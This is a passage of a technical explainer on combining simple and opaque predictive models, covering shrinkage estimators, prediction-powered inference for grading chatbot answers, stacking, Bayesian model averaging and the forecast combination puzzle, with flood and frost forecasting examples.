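If the second source also has unit variance, noise alone gives D an expected value of 20, so a value of 20 is not evidence of bias. A value of 80 suggests that the squared biases add up to about 60, or a typical bias of 2.4 on each quantity.

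This estimator has a lower total expected error than the unbiased source alone, whatever the biases are. It stays safe because the weight on the biased source falls faster than the gap grows. At D = 20 the rule moves the ten estimates a combined distance of 1.8 from the unbiased source. At D = 80 it moves them 0.9, and at D = 8,000 only 0.09. With a fixed weight based on the two variances, the error grows without limit as the bias grows. The fixed weight does better when the bias is very small, as Rosenman and colleagues point out, since it doesn't have to be estimated from the gap.

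Rosenman and colleagues extended the method to quantities measured with unequal precision. Their version gives more accurate estimates than the unbiased source alone if no single quantity accounts for more than a quarter of the total variance, after weighting each quantity by its importance. A user can check this condition before combining the sources.

The unbiased source in this literature is usually direct measurement. For Rosenman and colleagues, it is a randomised trial, and the biased source is a large database of patients whose treatment was not randomised. In flood forecasting, the closest equivalent to the trial would be river gauge readings. HBV, the simple model Norway's forecasters use, is interpretable but underestimated most flood peaks, so it can't serve as the unbiased source when paired with an opaque model.

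The theorem does not favour a model for being simple or interpretable. Treating the wrong source as unbiased can produce large errors, because the formula then attributes the whole disagreement to the other source. Suppose the simple model is assumed to be unbiased but is too low by 3 on each of ten quantities, the opaque model is in fact unbiased, and both have unit variance. The expected squared gap between them is 10 × (9 + 1 + 1) = 110. At that gap, the formula gives the simple model a weight of about 0.93, and this weight rises as the simple model's bias grows.

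### Prediction-powered inference

Direct measurements are often scarce because they are expensive, while an opaque model can produce predictions at almost no cost. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few measurements to correct many predictions.

One common use is grading AI systems. A company wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A second language model can grade every answer, but its grades may be too generous. People can grade only a small random sample. Let n be the number of answers with a human grade and N the number with only a machine grade. The plain estimator is

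**estimate = average machine grade on the N answers + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the n answers**

Suppose the machine accepts 80 percent of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 100, the machine accepts 82 percent and people accept 74 percent. The machine's acceptance rate on the sample is 8 points higher than people's, so the estimated share of the 10,000 answers that people would accept is 80 − 8 = 72 percent.

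The same calculation can start from the human figure of 74 percent. The machine accepts 82 percent of the sample but only 80 percent of the larger set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier, so the estimate drops by 2 points to 72 percent. If the machine's acceptance rate is too high by the same amount in both sets, that error cancels out. Any bias in the human grades remains, because the correction treats them as the truth.

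Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. They also show that when people label a simple random sample, a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The user can therefore get an unbiased estimate of the average without understanding the model.

The noise has two parts. Write Y for the human grade and f for the machine grade. The variance of the plain estimator is

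Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

When N is large, the first part of the variance is close to zero. Human grades alone give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the machine helps if Y − f varies less than Y does. If the human and machine grades have the same variance and correlation ρ, Var(Y − f) is 2(1 − ρ) times Var(Y). The plain estimator then beats human grades alone only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is below 0.5, using the machine's grades makes the estimate less precise.

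The tuned version avoids this by adding a *power-tuning parameter*, λ, which sets how strongly the machine predictions adjust the estimate:

**estimate = average human grade + λ × (average machine grade on the N answers − average machine grade on the n answers)**

At λ = 0 the user ignores the machine, and at λ = 1 the formula gives the plain estimator. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 74 + 0.5 × (80 − 82) = 73 percent. Although λ has the same range as the blend weight w, it has a different meaning. At λ = 1 the human grades still correct the machine's average level, whereas a blend with w = 1 would discard them.

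Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the value of λ that minimises the variance:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

When N is large, the variance at this λ is (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n, so the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ². The reduction is roughly half for a grader with a correlation of 0.7 and 9 percent for one with a correlation of 0.3.

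Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on six machine-translation datasets in which people had scored every translation. They estimated how much better one translation system was than another, using 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with machine scores only, and repeated each test 1,000 times. With the language-model grader GEMBA, intervals built from machine scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. Intervals that combined human and machine scores contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

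This is strong evidence against trusting a machine grader by itself, however many grades it produces, because more grades don't reduce its bias. It also shows that a biased grader can be useful. Gao and colleagues observe that even a grader whose scores are negatively correlated with human scores would save human labels, since the saving depends on the square of the correlation.

### The price of tuning with few labels

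The variance formula for the tuned version assumes that the user knows the best λ. In practice, the user estimates it from the same labels, which were already too few to give a good average. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their tuned intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but their proof applies only as the number of labels becomes large.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens with a limited number. They found that tuning pays only if the gain from the machine predictions exceeds the loss from estimating λ badly. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data and a very large N, the comparison comes down to whether the squared covariance is larger than the expected squared error in estimating it. That error is (Cov² + Var(Y) × Var(f))/(n − 1). Dividing both sides by Var(Y) × Var(f) turns the condition into

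ρ² > (ρ² + 1)/(n − 1)

which simplifies to

**|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)**

When the user estimates λ and the average from a single sample, the threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. Having fewer unlabelled cases raises it only slightly, to 0.25 with 20 labels and 100 unlabelled cases.

Users can also split the labels in half, estimate λ on one half and compute the average on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each λ is estimated from half as many labels, which raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2). The table follows from the formulas of Mani and colleagues. Its last two columns show how much the variance increases compared with using the labels alone when the predictions are useless (ρ = 0).

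| Labels | Threshold, single sample | Threshold, split sample | Cost if useless, single | Cost if useless, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 1% |

The variance added by estimating λ is small next to the possible reduction. With 20 labels in a single sample, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 55 percent, compared with 64 percent if λ were known. Tuning λ loses little when there is good reason to expect a correlation above 0.5. Forecasters face a similar loss when they estimate blend weights from short records.

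Splitting also avoids a problem that the table doesn't show. When users estimate λ from the whole sample, they pick the value that minimizes the observed variance, then measure that variance on the same data. Mani and colleagues proved that, with a very large N, the standard calculation always gives a lower variance than human labels alone, even if the machine predictions are random, so the intervals look better even when the estimate is no better. Outside the Gaussian case, using one sample twice also introduces a small bias.

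They tested both versions by drawing small samples from two real datasets 50,000 times. In one dataset, the predictions were based on AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, and had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. There, the tuned estimate beat the estimate from labels alone with at least about 10 labels without splitting, or about 20 with splitting. On the other dataset, of galaxy images, the thresholds were about 6 and 12.

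A correlation of 0.81 would meet the Gaussian thresholds with 4 and 8 labels. But the AlphaFold labels are yes-or-no values, and the simple formula seems too optimistic for such data. For the split version, Mani and colleagues also derived an exact variance that doesn't assume Gaussian data, which is safer to use when there are very few labels.

With 20 labels, the single-sample intervals in the AlphaFold test contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than the split-sample intervals or those from labels alone. But the single-sample estimates tended to have smaller errors than the split-sample ones. Skipping the split may therefore be reasonable for a user who needs only a best guess, but not for one who will act on the interval. Gao and colleagues reused their labels without splitting them, and list this as a limitation. In their simulations with extreme values, the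 usual test of whether one system is better than another gave too many false positives when there were few labels.

Analysts still need some prior view of the model's quality, because no calculation from the labels alone can replace it. Mani and colleagues suggest stating a plausible range for the model's accuracy and checking which method does best across it. In their example with yes-or-no labels, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but the tuned version was with 50.

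### Biases too small to detect

Combining an unbiased source with a biased one has the same weakness when there is only one quantity to estimate. Stein's result needs at least three quantities, and Oberst and colleagues explain that with only one, no rule can beat the unbiased source at every possible level of bias.

The bias is hard to estimate because the user has to infer it from the difference between the sources, which includes the noise of both. If the sources are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity.

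A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the unbiased source has a standard error of 1 and the other source has a bias but no noise. If the user knew the bias, the best weight on the biased source would be 1/(1 + bias²). The user doesn't know it, and so puts the observed gap in its place. The expected squared error, compared with 1 for the unbiased source alone, is then:

| Bias, in standard errors | Expected squared error |
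|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.03 |

Combining the two sources helps when the bias is below about one and a half standard errors. It does the most damage when the bias is somewhat larger than that, enough to hurt the estimate but still easily mistaken for noise. When the bias is much larger, the gap between the sources is so obvious that the rule almost ignores the biased one.

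The standard error of an average of n measurements is proportional to 1/√n, so the harmful biases are of about that size too. More measurements narrow the range of harmful biases but don't eliminate it. A bias of 0.2 is harmless when the standard error is 1 but harmful when it is 0.1. Results for very large samples look reassuring because they hold the bias fixed while the standard error shrinks, so any real bias eventually becomes obvious. Mani and colleagues compare this to their own threshold of roughly 1/√n, below which correlations are too weak to estimate well enough to use.

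Oberst and colleagues recommend plotting this kind of curve before choosing a method. In their simulations, a rule much like the one above tolerated more bias than several more elaborate proposals before it became worse than the unbiased source. *Introducing the b-value* (2026) fixes the combined estimate in advance and has the analyst vary the assumed size of the bias instead of estimating it.

### Adaptive shrinkage across many problems

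Many users of machine predictions need to estimate dozens or hundreds of related averages, which is where Stein's result helps. Li and Ignatiadis designed a two-stage method for this setting.

In the first stage they apply tuned prediction-powered inference to each problem separately, with its own λ. This gives an unbiased estimate for problem j with variance vⱼ. In the second stage they shrink each estimate toward the opaque model's average prediction for that problem. The tuned estimate gets a weight of

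**ω / (ω + vⱼ)**

and the model's average gets the rest. This is the credibility formula with the model's prediction as the collective mean, and ω is roughly the average squared error of that prediction. If ω is 0.01, a problem with a variance of 0.02 gives its tuned estimate a weight of one third, and a problem with a variance of 0.005 gives it two thirds.

All the problems share one ω. Li and Ignatiadis choose the value that minimises an unbiased estimate of the total error, and they can compute this estimate without knowing the right answers. As the number of problems grows, the method does at least as well as either the tuned estimates or the model's averages alone.

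A model may misjudge individual cases but get the average almost exactly right. The first stage, prediction-powered inference, can't take full advantage of this because it always corrects the model's average with a noisy estimate from the labels. The second stage can take advantage of it by shrinking toward the uncorrected average. The other problems provide the evidence on whether this is safe.

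Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on the average star ratings of 200 Amazon food products and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups. In each of 200 trials, they hid a random 80 percent of the labels and compared each estimate with the average over the full data. For the Amazon reviews, they used the language model BERT with and without extra training on reviews of other products. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

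| Method | Amazon, general BERT | Amazon, BERT with extra training | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Model predictions only | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 11.1 | 7.6 | 1.15 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

On its own, general BERT was less accurate than the labels, but once corrected with the labels, it more than halved the error. After extra training, BERT's uncorrected predictions were more accurate than the tuned estimates, and the second stage used them to reduce the error further. Adaptive shrinkage cut the error by 20, 48 and 13 percent in the three tests compared with tuning alone.

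The gains were again in the total error. In the galaxy test, adaptive shrinkage came closer to the truth than the labels alone in 67 percent of comparisons, and the tuned version did so in 68 percent. Some of the remaining cases are due to chance, since even a better method sometimes does worse in a single comparison. Still, the second stage lowered the galaxy error without helping a larger share of the groups.

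### One population

All these methods assume that we can learn about the unlabelled cases from the labelled ones. Prediction-powered inference requires both groups to come from the same population, as they do when someone labels a random subset. The tests described here met that condition because the researchers drew both groups at random from one dataset. Rosenman and colleagues similarly assume that a treatment has the same average effect in the trial and in the database, but they say this is unlikely to hold exactly in practice.

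The model must also be independent of the labels used to correct it. Lee and Kim show that if the same labels are used to train the model and then to measure its errors, the errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. They propose either training and testing on different parts of the labelled data or adjusting the variance to account for the reuse.

A failure of the first assumption is harder to fix. Suppose people graded 100 of the chatbot's answers last month, and this month its users ask harder questions. The machine still accepts 80 percent of the answers, but the true figure is now 60 percent. Correcting the machine's figure with last month's labels lowers it by only 8 points, to 72 percent. Setting λ to zero doesn't help, because the human average of 74 percent also describes last month, and any λ between zero and one gives an estimate between 72 and 74 percent. Grading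 more of last month's answers would narrow the interval without removing the error.

Green and Strawderman's guarantee fails in the same way. Gauge readings from before a dam was built are direct measurements, but they are biased estimates of the river's flow today. If an opaque model already accounts for the dam, its estimate will differ greatly from the old readings, and the formula will give most of the weight to the readings.

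## Stacking, and why equal weights are hard to beat

Credibility theory and prediction-powered inference weigh a model against something else, such as a class average or direct measurements. A forecaster with two models and a record of past outcomes can more directly choose the weight that would have best predicted those outcomes. *Stacking* is the standard way to do this. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed it for regression models in 1996. In practice, though, averaging the models with weights chosen from past data often predicts no better than a plain average, and sometimes worse.

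### How stacking works

1. Divide the past cases into groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, fit both models to the rest, and have each model predict the cases in the missing fold.
3. Repeat this for every fold, so that each past case has a prediction from each model that did not use its outcome. These are *out-of-fold predictions*.
4. Choose non-negative weights that sum to one and give the blend the smallest total error on those predictions.
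5. Refit both models to all the cases and blend their new forecasts with the chosen weights.

For two models, step 4 needs only one line of algebra. Let y be an outcome, s the simple model's prediction and o the opaque model's. The blend's error is (y − s) − w(o − s), so the weight that minimizes the squared error is

**w = Σ(y − s)(o − s) / Σ(o − s)²**

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, the forecaster uses the nearer limit. This is the Bates–Granger formula with averages from the record in place of the true variances and covariance.

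Suppose a forecaster has the peak flows of six storms. The simple model predicts the average peak of the storms on file. A more flexible model finds the most similar storm on file and repeats its peak. Storms 1 and 2 resemble each other, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. With each storm as its own fold, the predictions are:

| Storm | Actual peak | Simple model | Flexible model | Blend, w = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
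| 1 | 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.2 | 9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.8 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.6 | 14 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 6.8 | 10 | 9.1 |

The formula gives w = 74.88/103.68 = 0.72. The mean squared error is 19.7 for the simple model, 12.0 for the flexible one and 10.7 for the blend.

If the forecaster skips steps 2 and 3 and leaves every storm on file, each storm's closest match is itself. The flexible model then makes no errors on the filed storms, so the formula gives it all the weight, even though it is no better at predicting new ones.

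Most flexible models don't memorize their data so completely, but their errors on the data they were fitted to are still too low. For example, a linear regression that has the right form, with 30 coefficients fitted to 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, has an average squared error of about 0.7 on those cases and 1.3 on new outcomes for the same inputs. A simple model with a true error of 1.1 would look worse on the fitted cases even though it predicts new outcomes better. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction called Mallows' criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient. Here the penalty is 2 × 30/100 = 0.6, which brings 0.7 back up to 1.3. The criterion works only for linear models, so an opaque model needs out-of-fold predictions. If a supplier trained the opaque model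 and the forecaster can't refit it, the forecaster has to set the weight using cases that the supplier didn't use.

### Folds for data in time order

Random folds are suitable when the cases are independent, which daily river flows are not. With random folds, a model that predicts Tuesday's flow has usually been trained on both Monday's and Wednesday's. Suppose the flow moves each day by a random step with a variance of 1. Given the flows on the day before and the day after, a model can predict the day between with an error variance of 0.5. A real forecast can use only past flows, so its error variance is 1 for the next day and 10 for ten days ahead. Random folds would therefore raise a flexible model's score for filling gaps, which is no use in a forecast, but would not help a simple model that ignores neighboring days.

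With time-ordered folds, the forecaster fits both models to years 1 to 5 and predicts year 6, then fits them to years 1 to 6 and predicts year 7, and so on. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) use this order in their simulations for *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. In a series of 100 observations, they fit the models to the first 60, forecast the other 40, and score the combined forecasts on the last 20. But this approach gives no out-of-fold predictions for the earliest years. The first fits also use much less data than the final one, which usually hurts the flexible model more than the simple one.

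A compromise is to use whole years as folds and fit the weights on later years as well as earlier ones. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, set the weights for each autumn from the 19 other autumns in their record. This keeps neighboring days in the same fold, and it is reasonable if one autumn is of little use for predicting the next. But it would hide a gradual decline in one of the models, because the weight for an early year would depend partly on later years.

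### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging also sets weights from past data, but each weight is the probability that its model produced the data. The analyst gives every model a prior probability, updates it by Bayes' theorem, and averages the models' predictions using the updated probabilities as weights. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, recommends the method as protection against the false confidence that comes from choosing a single model. Steel cites a study of capital punishment in which the estimated number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9, depending on the model.

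The method behaves very differently from stacking when every candidate is wrong. Suppose the two models' errors are independent, with a variance of 1.1 for the simple model and 1.0 for the opaque one. Each model's forecast is a bell curve with the correct variance. Stacking gives a weight near w = 1.1/2.1 = 0.52, and the blend's error variance is also 0.52.

Under Bayesian averaging, each new case multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of the probability densities they gave to the outcome. The log odds therefore rise by an average of ½ × ln(1.1) = 0.048 per case in the opaque model's favor. Starting from even odds, they average 4.8 after 100 cases, which corresponds to a probability of 99 percent for the opaque model. But their standard deviation is about 10, so by then one of the models usually has more than 90 percent of the weight, and the simple model, which is the worse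 one, is ahead about a third of the time. After 10,000 cases the opaque model has practically all the weight, and the error variance is about 1.0, nearly twice that of stacking.

More data make this worse because the calculation assumes that one candidate is true, so a longer record only identifies the closest one more firmly. That is the right outcome if one of the models is true, but a flood forecaster has little reason to believe that either a set of soil equations or a neural network is. Steel also warns that the weights are usually sensitive to the prior assumptions, and that this sensitivity does not disappear as the data grow.

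### Weights that vary with the input

One model may be better in snowmelt and the other in rain, so a single weight can be a poor compromise. Stacking can fit a gate instead. The simplest gate has a separate weight for each region or type of case. A smoother one makes the weight a function of some signal x, such as a deviation signal:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The forecaster chooses a and b to minimize the blend's error on the out-of-fold predictions.

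Cunen and colleagues combined two forecasts of the first hard freeze after October 1, fitting a separate weight at each of 103 locations in Norway and neighboring areas. The seasonal forecast was issued on September 1 and ran to the end of December. The newer forecast started on September 30 but reached only 46 days ahead. The seasonal forecast received most of the weight along the coast, where the freeze often comes after the newer forecast has ended. The newer forecast received a high weight in the far north and inland, where frost comes early. A meteorologist could have predicted this pattern, which is some evidence that the weights were not just noise.

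A gate needs more data than a single weight because each of its weights is fitted to only some of the cases. If errors are normally distributed and independent from case to case, fitting one weight to n cases raises the blend's expected squared error by a fraction of about 1/(n − 2). A single weight fitted to 100 cases adds 1 percent, while ten regional weights fitted to 10 cases each add 12.5 percent. Suppose the simple model's error variance is 1.5, the opaque model's is 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight must then vary between regions with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 before regional weights beat the single one. A forecaster would most like a separate weight for extreme storms, but fitting one to five recorded storms would add 33 percent.

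Each region's weights can also be estimated partly from other regions' data, just as credibility theory uses data from other policyholders to estimate one policyholder's risk. Cunen and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on elevation, or assuming that nearby places have similar weights, and expect that this would have made their weights more stable.

### The forecast combination puzzle

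Fitting even a single weight is often not worth it. In 2004 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term *forecast combination puzzle* for the repeated finding that simple averages outperform more sophisticated combinations. Wang and colleagues trace the evidence back several decades. In a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 time series, the simple average did better than the individual models. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. In a study of forecasts for economic growth and unemployment, few schemes did better than the simple average.

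Two of the main explanations concern the error from estimating a weight and the size of the possible gain. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis found in 2009 that when equal weights are best, fitting the weights only adds error, a result Frazier and colleagues cite. The added error is roughly the average squared distance between the fitted blend's forecasts and the equal-weight ones. Gerda Claeskens and colleagues made a related point by treating the weight as a random quantity, which adds its own variance to the forecast. Graham Elliott calculated in 2011 how much the best weight could improve on equal weights, and found that the gain is often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it.

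For two models, these explanations fit into one inequality. Write G for the average squared gap between the forecasts and ρ for the correlation of their errors. Equal weights cost (vS − vO)²/(4G) more than the best weight. Fitting a weight costs 1/(n − 2) of the blend's error variance at the best weight. The fitted weight has the lower expected error when

**n − 2 > 4·vS·vO·(1 − ρ²) / (vS − vO)²**

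The next table sets vO = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Simple model's error variance | Best w | Extra error from equal weights | Cases before a fitted weight does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.3% | about 330 |
| 1.25 | 0.61 | 1.7% | about 60 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 5.6% | about 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 17% | 8 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 75% | 4 |

The first two rows explain most of the puzzle. When two models are about equally accurate, a forecaster needs a long record to improve on equal weights, and the improvement is tiny. In the airline example, the mean squared errors were 196 and 188. The inequality implies that a forecaster would need roughly 1,600 months of data, or more than 130 years, to gain less than a tenth of a percent.

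The third row is closer to the Norwegian flood models. Their average scores of 0.77 and 0.85 imply that one model's squared error is about 1.5 times the other's. If the correlation is near 0.5, equal weights would give a squared error around 6 percent higher than the best weights would, and 20 independent cases would be enough to estimate weights that do better than equal ones.

### Tests that can't tell the schemes apart

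Some reported ties between fitted and equal weights may come from weak tests. Frazier and colleagues simulated series for which they knew the best weight. They fitted the models and the weight to the first half of each series, then used the second half to test whether the fitted blend beat an equal-weight one. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. This held for both squared error and the logarithmic score.

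A calculation for the third row of the table shows why. On a typical case, the squared errors of the equal-weight blend and the best blend differ by far more than 0.05, the best blend's average advantage, so it takes about 300 test cases for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. A forecaster needs only about 20 cases before a fitted weight can be expected to beat equal weights, but about 300 to show that it does. A study with 50 test cases could therefore find no significant difference even if equal weights caused a 6 percent loss.

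Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, proved that in large samples the variation in a combination's performance comes from fitting the component models and that, to a first approximation, fitting the weights adds none. They present this as contradicting Claeskens and colleagues, but the conflict is smaller than it seems. The error curve is flat near the best weight, so a small mistake in the weight increases the error very little, and this increase shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. It is negligible with thousands of daily observations but noticeable with 20 yearly ones.

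Zischke et al. and Frazier et al. both recommend fitting the models and the weight together in one step where feasible, so that each model can specialize in what the other misses. But a trusted simple model whose coefficients were chosen to complement a neural network may predict poorly without it, and the forecaster would then lose a fallback. The accuracy measures in both papers don't capture this disadvantage.

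### Matching the best model or beating it

Qian and colleagues argue that much of the puzzle comes from confusing two aims. In *combining for adaptation*, one candidate is already about as good as any blend could be, but the forecaster doesn't know which, so the sensible aim is to match it. In *combining for improvement*, the models contain different information, and a good blend can beat all of them.

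Matching the best blend of models is harder than matching the best single model. With K models and T forecasts, the unavoidable extra loss in matching the best model is, in the worst case, of the order of log(K)/T. For the best blend, it is of the order of K·log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K². With two models and 100 forecasts, the second figure is about 11 times the first, although the theory leaves the constants open. Bayesian model averaging is one of the methods with the smaller loss. It tends to concentrate its weight on one model, which is an advantage when there is a best model to match.

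Qian and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first, one model used the variable that drove the outcome and the other predicted only the historical average. A method called AFTER, which lowers a model's weight exponentially as its errors accumulate, did about as well as equal weights or better throughout. Setting the weights by regressing the outcome on the two forecasts did worse than AFTER, and also worse than equal weights when the signal was weak. In the second situation, each model used one of two equally important variables. Equal weights then beat AFTER, because the average was better than either model alone and AFTER is designed only to match the better one. Someone who tested only AFTER in the second situation, or only regression with a weak signal in the first, would have found the puzzling result that equal weights beat estimated ones.

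Equal weights can do much worse in the first situation. With a long record, averaging the good model with the useless one adds a quarter of the variance that the good model explains to the squared error. If that variance is five times the noise variance, the equal-weight blend has 2.25 times the good model's squared error. Equal weights also do badly in the last row of the earlier table, where the opaque model has a quarter of the simple model's error variance. There the blend is 75 percent worse than the opaque model alone, and four independent cases are enough for fitted weights to do better. The plain average's good reputation comes mostly from comparisons between models of similar quality.

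Forecasters often create that similarity by discarding weak models first. Qian and colleagues ranked 20 regression models and combined only the best ones. When they kept the top 10 percent, equal weights did almost as well as AFTER. When they kept 80 percent, AFTER's error was about 5 percent lower than that of equal weights in one typical setting. Equal weights also overcount duplicates. If a forecaster averages two neural networks that make nearly the same predictions with one other model, the two networks get two thirds of the weight.

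Changing conditions can favor equal weights too. In another simulation, the rules behind the series changed twice in 150 steps, and every scheme that used the whole history did 0.5 to 5 percent worse than the plain average. When the weights were based on only the last 20 steps, AFTER did 5 percent better than the average, while regression had a 64 percent larger error because it had too few cases to fit.

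A forecaster who can't tell which situation applies can treat the plain average as one more candidate. Qian and colleagues make three combined forecasts, using equal weights, AFTER and regression, and then apply AFTER to those three. In theory, the final forecast comes close to the lowest error among the best single model, the plain average and the regression, and the only extra error comes from matching the best candidate. In their simulations, the final forecast stayed close to equal weights when the signal was weak and close to regression when the signal was strong.

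### Recent comparisons

In the hard-freeze study, equal weights did worse than most of the fitted schemes. The table gives a score for the predicted date, averaged over the 103 locations, and lower scores are better. The corrected forecasts had their average and spread adjusted to match local temperature records before they were combined.

| Forecast | Corrected inputs | Raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
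| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast alone | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Newer forecast alone | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| One fitted weight per location | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Weight plus two further parameters | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected inputs, the fitted weight improved on equal weights by 3 percent. Adding two parameters to correct the blend's bias and spread removed that gain, because 19 years of data were too few to fit three parameters. With raw inputs, the three-parameter scheme was the only one to beat the record of past dates, because the forecasts had large biases that the extra parameters could correct.

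Cunen and colleagues suggest that combination works better in meteorology than in economics because weather forecasts come from physical models rather than statistics on past data. Another likely reason is the difference in range. No single weight suits both a coastal site, where the newer forecast often ends too early, and an inland one. The 3 percent is also less certain than it would be with 103 independent locations, because neighboring places share the same autumns and the data cover only 20 autumns.

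Their simulations support Qian and colleagues' distinction. With 20 years of training data and two equally informative sources, every combination beat both sources. When one source was much better, every combination, including those with fitted weights, did worse than that source alone.

Other recent work has found smaller gains. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network on simulated series that mixed two standard types of forecasting model, so that it learned to combine them without a separate step for the weights. The network improved on the strongest earlier results for several datasets in the Monash archive, a public collection of time series. They describe it as competitive with a simple equal-weight combination on real data, and in some cases better, so it had no consistent lead over a method that needs no data to set its weights.

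### How tightly to constrain the weights

Equal weights are the strictest constraint on how forecasts are combined. Zou and colleagues compared several looser options, including no constraint, weights that sum to 1, weights between 0 and 1, and weights that meet both conditions, which is the usual rule in stacking. Tighter constraints generally add bias to the forecast and reduce its variance.

In their simulations, with 10,000 observations, weights with looser constraints usually predicted better. In one test, each of 11 models used its own small group of variables. Unconstrained weights had a mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 6.18 for weights that had to be non-negative and sum to one. Each model explained a separate part of the outcome, so the right combination was close to the sum of the forecasts rather than their average. The tighter constraints did better when the inputs had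 many extreme values and the models shared variables.

Two models of the same river are closer to the second kind of case, since each is meant to predict the whole flow. Keeping their weights summing to one also has a practical benefit. If the weights sum to 0.9, the blend falls short by a tenth of the actual flow, on top of the models' own errors. That shortfall is 10 at a flow of 100 but 200 at a flow of 2,000, so a sum that fitted ordinary weather well could do the most harm in a flood.

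### Shrinking toward equal weights

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between a fitted weight and one half. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed in 1990 to shrink fitted weights toward equal ones:

**w = ½ + k × (fitted weight − ½)**

At k = 0 this gives equal weights, and at k = 1 the fitted weight. The best k has the form of a credibility factor, the squared distance of the true best weight from one half divided by the sum of that squared distance and the variance of the fitted weight. When the simple model's error variance is 1.5 and there are 20 cases, equal weights and the fitted weight each raise mean squared error about 5.6 percent above what the true best weight would give. The best k is then one half, which cuts the increase to 2.8 percent. Shrinkage is most useful near this point, where the two methods perform about equally well.

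The forecaster can apply the same idea as a penalty, by adding λ(w − ½)² to the sum of squared errors before minimizing it. This is equivalent to adding imaginary past cases in which equal weights were best. The six storms gave a weight of 0.72, with a standard error of roughly 0.35. A penalty equivalent to 20 imaginary storms reduces the weight to 0.55.

The best k depends on the true best weight, which is unknown and hard to estimate from a single short record. A service with many catchments can estimate k from how much more the fitted weights vary between catchments than they would by chance, just as an actuary estimates K.

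Equal weights are not always the right target for shrinkage. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) shrink toward weights based on each forecaster's past performance and give less weight to current forecasts far from the group's center. Their method beat the standard alternatives on Walmart sales and on a survey of professional economic forecasters.

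Both of those tests involved groups of forecasters, and the method behaves differently with only two. If the center is the midpoint, both forecasts are always equally far from it, so that part of the rule pushes the weight toward one half, and pushes harder the more the two models disagree. This is a poor response to disagreement when one model has a much better record than the other. A more sensible target then is the weight that worked in similar catchments, which replaces ½ in the penalty and leaves the rest unchanged.

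## Rules that limit the damage a wrong model can do

The weights described so far all come from past cases, so they can mislead a forecaster whose next case is different. Computer scientists, control engineers and bank regulators have developed rules that limit the loss a wrong model can cause, without assuming that the future resembles the past. No rule can guarantee a small loss whatever happens. These rules can only keep the loss close to some baseline, such as the loss from the simple model or from the best decision in hindsight. If the baseline is poor, the guaranteed result may be poor too.

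### Taking advice on whether to rent or buy

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, but doesn't know how many days they will ski. In hindsight, the cheapest choice is to buy at once if the season lasts ten days or more, and otherwise to rent throughout. A company choosing between renting cloud servers and buying machines faces the same problem. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst this costs 19 when buying at once would have cost 10, so the skier never pays more than twice the minimum.

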